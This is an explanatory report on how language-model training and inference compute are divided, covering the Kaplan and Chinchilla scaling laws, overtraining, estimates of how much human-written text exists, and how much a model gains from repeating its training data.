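# The limits of training data and the shift to inference-time compute in language models

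## Where is compute spent in a language model, and what does each kind buy?

A large language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Training a model takes compute, and so does each use of it. Until about 2024, progress came mostly from training larger models on more text. Since then, developers have also improved results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. A common claim is that this approach has replaced the earlier one. Testing that claim requires some idea of what each kind of compute does, what it costs and how much text it uses.

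### From raw text to a working assistant

Few leading developers publish full accounts of their training runs. The Allen Institute for AI does for its open Olmo models, so the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is a convenient example.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens that really came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the main part of this stage used 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 processors (Nvidia chips for data centres), then another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Midtraining, a short further stage of next-token prediction, added two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no particular training in answering questions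 or following instructions.

Post-training took about nine days. The Olmo team first had the model imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chat models useful, also belongs to this stage. The theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team ran each step several times with different settings. The last reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The whole training process lasted 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Other developers arrange post-training differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes training separate specialists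 in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to match them all.

Training stages differ far more in data than in time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training uses under 1% of the text, yet it took roughly a sixth of the calendar time for the larger model. This is partly because runs were repeated, and partly because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate the model's attempts at the tasks.

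Pretraining still uses most of the compute in final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy use of the Olmo 3 series, reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million of the 1.49 million processor-hours in all final runs, across both model sizes and every variant. That total excludes the about 4.9 million processor-hours the developers used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. They generated it on an older type of chip, so the hours are not directly comparable.

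Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* similarly describes pretraining as creating latent abilities that later techniques elicit, though it notes that newer methods can make the phases harder to distinguish.

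### Measuring how well a model predicts

The usual measure of pretraining is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the true next token. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each word is one token and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.1 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46. Perplexity is e raised to that average, about 4.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. If training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.2, log-perplexity falls to 1.23.

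A lower log-perplexity is better, but nobody knows how low it can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. Results on computer code and on novels are not comparable because the measure depends on the text, and developers use different test sets. According to OpenAI, a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, improves what the model can do without lowering its log-perplexity, so the measure tracks pretraining but does not reflect much of the improvement that comes after it.

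### What a token costs

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard rules for estimating a model's compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Processing one token, called a forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

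For Olmo 3, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. Generating a thousand-token answer with the same model takes 2 × 32 billion × 1,000, or 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, so pretraining takes more than ten billion times as much compute.

The training rule, 6ND, is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N in the compute rules means the number of active parameters. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so generating a token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP.

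The other adjustment is for attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. The compute it needs grows with the length of that text, and the rules leave it out. This omission mattered little when Kaplan and colleagues trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but some models now accept a million. Good design can limit the growth. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that going from about 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the FLOP per generated token by only a quarter. The same report lists memory and data transfer, as well as arithmetic, as obstacles to cheaper service, so FLOP counts understate the cost of running a model.

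### Two laws for dividing a budget

Training takes 6ND operations, so a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller one trained on more.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. Loss fell smoothly along power laws, with diminishing returns. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so most new compute should go into making the model larger. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

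Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and reached a different result. They described the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

in which E is the part that no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. From this and two other methods they concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. To test the prediction they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

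The original paper's conclusion has held up better than the constants in its formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's figures and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. The errors came from rounded exponents and a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, and they imply a ratio of around 20, in agreement with the original paper's other two methods.

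With these constants, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a total of 0.182. Chinchilla used the same compute, but its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a total of 0.156. Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The floor, E, is still poorly known, since the correction moved it by 0.12, not much less than Chinchilla's total penalty.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the original paper. Its parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

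### Why the laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so measurements taken partway through came before the rate had dropped and made short training look worse than it was.

This explained only a small part of the discrepancy. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its suspected causes one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two data sets, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the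 learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up took up most of the optimal training time for small models. Matching the learning rate's decay to each run, as Hoffmann's explanation required, lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the optimizer's settings to each model size, with no decay, the exponent was 0.50, which matches Chinchilla's value.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into the numbers that the model works with. These are a negligible share of a large model, but not of the very small models in the 2020 study. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate Kaplan's range of sizes with Kaplan's way of counting, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations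 differ in emphasis, but in both, parts of the model that hardly matter at scale distorted the trend at small sizes, and extrapolating that trend led to the wrong prediction for larger models.

### A hundred times the compute, ten times the text

Under Chinchilla's split, the data requirement grows as the square root of compute, because substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 0.3D². A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires ten times the text and ten times the parameters.

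Training Chinchilla took 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A compute-optimal successor with 100 times as much compute would have 700 billion parameters and train on 14 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase would mean 7 trillion parameters and 140 trillion tokens. Under Kaplan's law, each of these increases in compute would have multiplied the data by only about 3.5, rather than 10. The change of exponent therefore turned text from a minor concern into a resource that developers might run out of, since the amount people have written is limited.

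The factor of ten is approximate. Hoffmann's three methods give between 10 and 12, and the corrected constants give a little over 9. All of these figures assume that every training token is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when a model passes over a limited text many times. In the paper's experiments, a shortage of text raised loss more for larger models, whereas the formula implies the same increase for models of every size.

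### Overtraining

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio doesn't account for compute used after training. A model with many users will process many tokens, each taking 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Overtraining means training on more than the compute-optimal amount of data to get a smaller model of the same quality.

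Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but running it would take half as much per token, a saving of 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The smaller model would have used less compute in total after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that number in under a month.

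Developers have gone far in this direction, as the ratios for some of the models above show. The last column includes only the parameters active for a generated token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
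| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion active) | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (16 billion active) | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 |

How overtrained the DeepSeek models are depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters almost exactly matches Chinchilla's if one counts total parameters, but is more than thirty times higher if one counts only active ones. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models in which every parameter is active, so it doesn't settle which count to use. The economic motive for overtraining is clear either way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate each token, less than a quarter of what Chinchilla uses. It uses half as much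 to process each token of the user's prompt as it does to generate one.

Using more compute per question strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the scaling laws to models that make several attempts at each problem, with fixed compute budgets for pretraining and inference. A smaller model can make more attempts within the same budget, and the best choice was substantially smaller, and trained on more text, than Chinchilla's rule prescribes. The result held across eight tasks and after post-training, but the study did not test it at larger scales. Relying on smaller models to save inference compute makes the limited supply of text a bigger problem, because they need more training data.

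### Two meanings of "shift to inference"

Inference is the use of a trained model, and a shift towards it can mean two things. One is that a model uses more compute on each answer. If a 70-billion-parameter model replies in 500 tokens, the reply takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the same model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 41 times as much compute. Longer reasoning can make up for a smaller model size on some tasks but not others. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller Flash model matched the larger Pro model on reasoning when given a larger thinking budget, but still trailed it on tests of knowledge.

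The other meaning is that inference takes a larger share of developers' total compute. That share depends on the number of users and the size of training runs as much as on the length of answers. By the rules above, inference has used as much compute as pretraining once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (2N × 3D = 6ND), or 4.2 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. A popular model can reach that point even with short answers. Inference's share can also fall while answers become much longer, if training budgets grow faster still.

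Training and inference compute also overlap. Olmo 3's developers spent 4.9 million processor-hours on synthetic data, running finished models, which is inference, to produce material for training. The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning are also inference done for training, so any figure for inference's share of compute depends on how its compilers classify this work.

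## How much human-written text is there to train on?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, published the best-known estimate of the supply of text in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024. Its researchers estimated how much text people have written and made public, then projected when a single training run would use all of it. Developers could keep training models after that point, but they could no longer enlarge their data sets with public text as fast as before.

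### The first forecast

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of high-quality text separately from the rest. About half of the data developers were then using was text scraped from the web (much of it filtered), 15–20% was books, 10–20% was scientific papers, and most of the remainder was code and news. They estimated how many digitized books, papers and public code repositories existed, assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a full data set, and arrived at about 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token.

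The largest data sets of the time held about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year. Epoch's median date for running out of high-quality text was early or mid-2024, depending on the projection method. For low-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's central estimate of all high-quality text, and data sets kept growing. The forecast had defined text worth training on too narrowly. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the paper under the same title and gave two reasons for the change. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. There was also evidence that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of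 benefit, which added a further factor of two to five.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which the team inferred from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, measured how common each was in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team's median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is fragile, because Google's ordinary search page reported about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface the team used.

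The team estimated that these pages contain 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 per page. Much of this text is unsuitable for training, and they assumed that between 10% and 40% would remain after filtering, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Multiplying by two to five to account for repeated use gives about 100 to 1,000 trillion, with a logarithmic midpoint of around 320 trillion. The published estimate, which combines probability distributions rather than end points, is 300 trillion tokens with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That interval is probably too narrow, since the page count alone is uncertain by a factor of twelve.

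The 300 trillion figure is an "effective" stock, in which a good page counts three times if a model can usefully train on it three times. The amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

### When a training run would use it all

According to Villalobos and colleagues, the largest training sets were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 300 trillion in about 3.4 years, or late 2027. The stock also grows slowly in the meantime. The team combined this trend with a second projection, based on the compute-optimal amount of data for the expected growth in training compute. The combined projection had a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

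A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would train a model with 15 trillion parameters. The run would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 46,000 times as much as Chinchilla. The paper's figure is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP because it is based on a projected stock of about 400 trillion tokens by 2028.

Overtraining brings forward the date when the text runs out, because a smaller model needs less compute to train on the same text. The table applies the 6ND rule (training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens) to a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens and includes Epoch AI's projected dates.

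| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Compute to use 300 trillion tokens | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 100 (5× overtrained) | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100× overtrained) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The bottom row comes from a simple model of a developer's profits, in which customers buy more tokens when a model is better or cheaper. Depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price, the most profitable ratio of training tokens to parameters ranged from nearly the compute-optimal ratio to about 100 times it. The team considered fivefold overtraining reasonable for the largest models. Overtraining tends to fall as models get larger. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained almost a hundredfold, and the 70-billion version about elevenfold.

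After reaching the limit, a developer could still enlarge the model and keep the text fixed. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the penalties for finite size and finite data add up to 0.023 for a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. Making the model infinitely large would remove the size penalty but leave the data penalty of 0.010. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this strategy could deliver as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They thought it could keep progress going, at a slowing rate, for three to six years.

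### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish the size of their training sets. The figures below for Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Trinity Large come from a table kept by Tramel, a synthetic-data researcher at Nvidia. The SmolLM3 figure is the sum of the stages listed in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The rest come from the developers' reports and model cards.

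| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% |
| Trinity Large | 2025 | 17 trillion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | over 35 trillion | 12% |
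| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | 15% |

The forecast was almost exactly right for a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared about twelve months after Llama 3 and used 2.4 times as many tokens. If the trend had continued, the largest training sets would have reached about 150 trillion tokens by late 2026, but the largest in the table has 45 trillion. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, used about as much text as Qwen3 had a year earlier.

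The 2025 projection, which assumed hundredfold overtraining, did not come true either, at least among these models. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, was trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter, nearly 190 times the compute-optimal ratio. But such ratios are feasible mainly because the models are small, so reaching them takes only a modest amount of text.

A shortage of good text may explain part of the slowdown. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" and concludes that getting more out of each token is becoming critical. Moonshot had trained the model on only 15.5 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock estimated by Epoch AI. Either Moonshot's quality standard was much stricter than Epoch AI's, or the company could not collect most of the text Epoch AI counted. Moonshot then continued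 pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

Token counts are also a rough measure of how much text a model was trained on, because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes one that can merge several words into a single token, and estimates that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers its developers compared. The data sets also overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together. About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, which other developers can use too. Many of the totals also include synthetic data, so the share of human-written text is smaller than the table suggests.

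### What the leading laboratories don't publish

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not give exact token counts for their leading models, so the trend in the table may not hold for them. The EU's AI Act, which was meant to make training data more transparent, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a common form for this summary.

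Compliance started slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. More summaries have appeared since, but AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, still lists models whose summaries its compilers could not find, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The summaries that do exist give size only in broad ranges. The top category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a laboratory that had trained on 200 trillion tokens would report the same category as one that had used 11 trillion. Maynard, who collects the summaries, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in that category alongside the much smaller SmolLM3. In a later comparison of 11 summaries, Maynard counted six in the top category and five in the one below, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

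Even knowing how much compute a training run took would only narrow the range of possible dataset sizes. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 129 trillion at 100 per parameter. At 2,000 per parameter it would use 577 trillion, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Outsiders usually know neither the ratio nor how much of the text was repeated or machine-written. A leading laboratory may therefore have already used most of the public text it considers worth using.

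### Blocked crawlers, lawsuits and licences

Epoch AI's estimate counts text that search engines can find, whether or not its owners allow developers to train on it, and many owners have withdrawn permission. Nature reported in December 2024 on an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that examines AI data sets. In the best and most-used web sources within three common data sets, the share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

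These restrictions would have little effect on the forecast. If the whole stock shrank by a third, from 300 to 200 trillion tokens, data sets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would reach the limit less than six months sooner. The loss matters more for the quality of the data than for the date of the limit, since the audit found the losses in the most valuable sources. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a company that copied a site in 2022 still has the copy, while a newcomer has to pay for the text or do without it.

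Courts are still deciding whether owners can demand payment for past copying. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. AI companies' usual defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges accepted this defence in June 2025, though one of them said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the defence for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries, but distinguished that tool from generative AI. The newspapers' suits were still pending in November 2026. The rulings have not measurably reduced the supply of text so far, but they have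 made a developer's choice of sources a financial risk.

Developers can also buy access to data. OpenAI told *Nature* that it uses public text as well as non-public data from partnerships. In the July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that the industry spends about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, excluding laboratories' own data work, and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030. The essay mentions Anthropic's scanning of printed books as one way to turn offline text into training data. It also argues that exclusive data will make different laboratories' models less alike, because until now they have learned from much the same internet.

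### "Peak data" and the objections to it

The idea that text was running out reached a wide audience in December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that data had peaked. He said that pretraining in its current form would "unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet" (quoted in Tramel, 2026). Tramel contrasts this with a November 2025 remark by Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. Vinyals said that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

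The two statements are compatible. Vinyals was talking about the quality of the models, which can improve without more text, and Sutskever was talking about the supply of text. That supply had not literally peaked, since people keep adding to the web, and the largest disclosed data set of 2024 was a twentieth of the stock of text Epoch AI estimated. But developers had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to multiply their training text every year just by collecting more of the web.

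Estimates based on the indexed web miss some of what people write. Most posts on Facebook, Instagram and X are closed to search engines, and private messages are closed to everyone but the participants and sometimes the platform. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by taking four of the best-documented sites and dividing each one's text by its share of web traffic. Facebook, with about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, implied a total of 3,000 trillion. Reddit, which is public and served as a check, implied only 140 trillion. They used the average, 760 trillion, although the Facebook and Reddit figures differ by a factor of about twenty.

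The paper's estimate for messages is about 165 trillion tokens a year, based on 100 billion messages a day, the volume on Meta's apps in 2020, and an average of 4.5 tokens per message. This is probably too low. The average message had 5.66 words, which is about 7 tokens at the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token. That would give roughly 260 trillion tokens a year.

Even so, the team calculated that all this private text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. If demand rises by a factor of 2.4 a year, a stock three times as large lasts about 15 months longer. The gain would be smaller in practice because rival companies hold the text, much of it is trivial or duplicated, and training on private conversations would be a serious breach of privacy. Some companies do use what their own customers produce. Meta trains on audio and images from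 its virtual-reality headsets, according to Nature, but Zoom's terms rule out using customers' content.

Images and video could be a large additional source of training data. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens of text and concluded that the world's video was equivalent to around a quadrillion tokens, too little to change their forecast much. Their estimate appears to be too low by a factor of three. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years' worth at 30 tokens per second comes to 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion in the paper. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives more than 4 quadrillion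 tokens, eight times the text of the indexed web.

The larger uncertainty is how much text a given amount of video can replace, which nobody has established. If most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, a second of video is worth at most 4 or 5 tokens, and the total falls to about 600 trillion. LeCun's comparison counts raw visual data, much of which is redundant and may teach a model little about law or programming.

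New writing adds to the stock of usable text, but Epoch AI estimates that the stock grows by less than 10% a year. The size of Google's index fluctuated over a decade without a clear upward trend. Pages also disappear, and studies have found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Growth of 10% would still add 30 trillion tokens a year to the effective stock, as much as many developers now use in total, but it wouldn't keep pace with data sets that more than double annually.

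Developers could pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. At that price, the $7 billion a year that developers now pay data suppliers would buy at most about 3 trillion tokens. According to willdepue, demand is shifting towards specialist material such as experts' work, difficult tasks and simulated working environments, where a small amount of data can be worth its cost.

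## What is gained by training on the same text again?

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumes that a model can learn from the same text more than once. The best-known test of that assumption dates from 2023. Later work suggests that repeating text helps less than that test implied when developers train in the usual way, and more when they change the training method.

### The 2023 formula

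Most earlier language models were trained on each piece of text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,500 epochs, or full passes through the data. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were trained on the same total number of tokens. One was trained on 178 billion different tokens, and the other made four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher on text that neither model had trained on.

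The formula for the value of repetition assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Summing the series and simplifying gives the amount of "effective" data:

D' = U + U R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. D' replaces the token count in the Chinchilla formula. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one. The table shows what that implies.

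| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 × U | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.6 × U | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 × U | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 × U | 0 |

If there are about 100 trillion distinct tokens of good public text, training on them four times would help a model as much as training once on about 370 trillion distinct tokens. Further passes could raise that equivalent to at most 1,640 trillion.

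The formula cannot describe harmful repetition, because D' never falls. Some models got worse with too many passes, and the team left most of those runs out of the fit. They expected better training settings to prevent the problem.

### Why repetition leads to overfitting

On the first pass, a model predicts each token before training on it, so it can only do well by using patterns learned from other text. On later passes it can also do well by memorizing. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The meeting moved to Thursday". Knowledge of English makes a day of the week likely, but only memory of that page makes "Thursday" nearly certain. Training raises the probability of "Thursday" whether the model learns the general pattern or memorizes the page. After many passes the model gives almost all the probability to "Thursday", so its loss is very high if a similar sentence in new text ends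 with "Monday". Overfitting occurs when loss on the training text keeps falling while loss on new text rises.

When a model trains on the same text many times, its training loss can fall almost to zero. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 200-million-parameter model reached a loss below 0.01, which amounts to near-perfect recall, after 160 passes, while an 80-million-parameter model needed 512. Larger models have more capacity to memorize, so they overfit sooner on the same text.

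Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a scaling law that accounts for the harm from repeating data. Their simplest version counts repeated tokens as if they were new, then adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of repeats (R) and the number of parameters (N), and falls with the amount of unique text (U). In a fuller version, each extra pass over the text adds a larger penalty than the one before.

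Muennighoff and colleagues used their 2023 formula to recommend putting extra compute into more passes before a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues' law implies that, beyond some compute budget, a larger model with fewer passes is better. They tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their law's choice of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the 2023 formula's choice of 950 million parameters and seven passes.

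### Measuring the value of a repeat

In both laws, the value of a repeated token comes from a fitted curve. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. For each model size, they trained on increasing amounts of fresh text, then used those results to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as a run with repeats. Their main experiments covered models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes over the same text.

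A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. This gives about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300, whereas the 2023 formula gives about 25. Part of the difference may come from the training method, since Chai and Xiong used none of the usual protections against overfitting. After that many passes by their formula, training on the text is worth training once on about three times as much new text at 20 tokens per parameter, and five to six times as much at 300. Epoch AI assumed a similar factor of two to five.

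Chai and Xiong also explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate repetition. The extra loss from repetition depends almost entirely on the number of repeats times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens, which is the same quantity as in Lovelace's penalty. With a fixed supply of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number of passes stayed near four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

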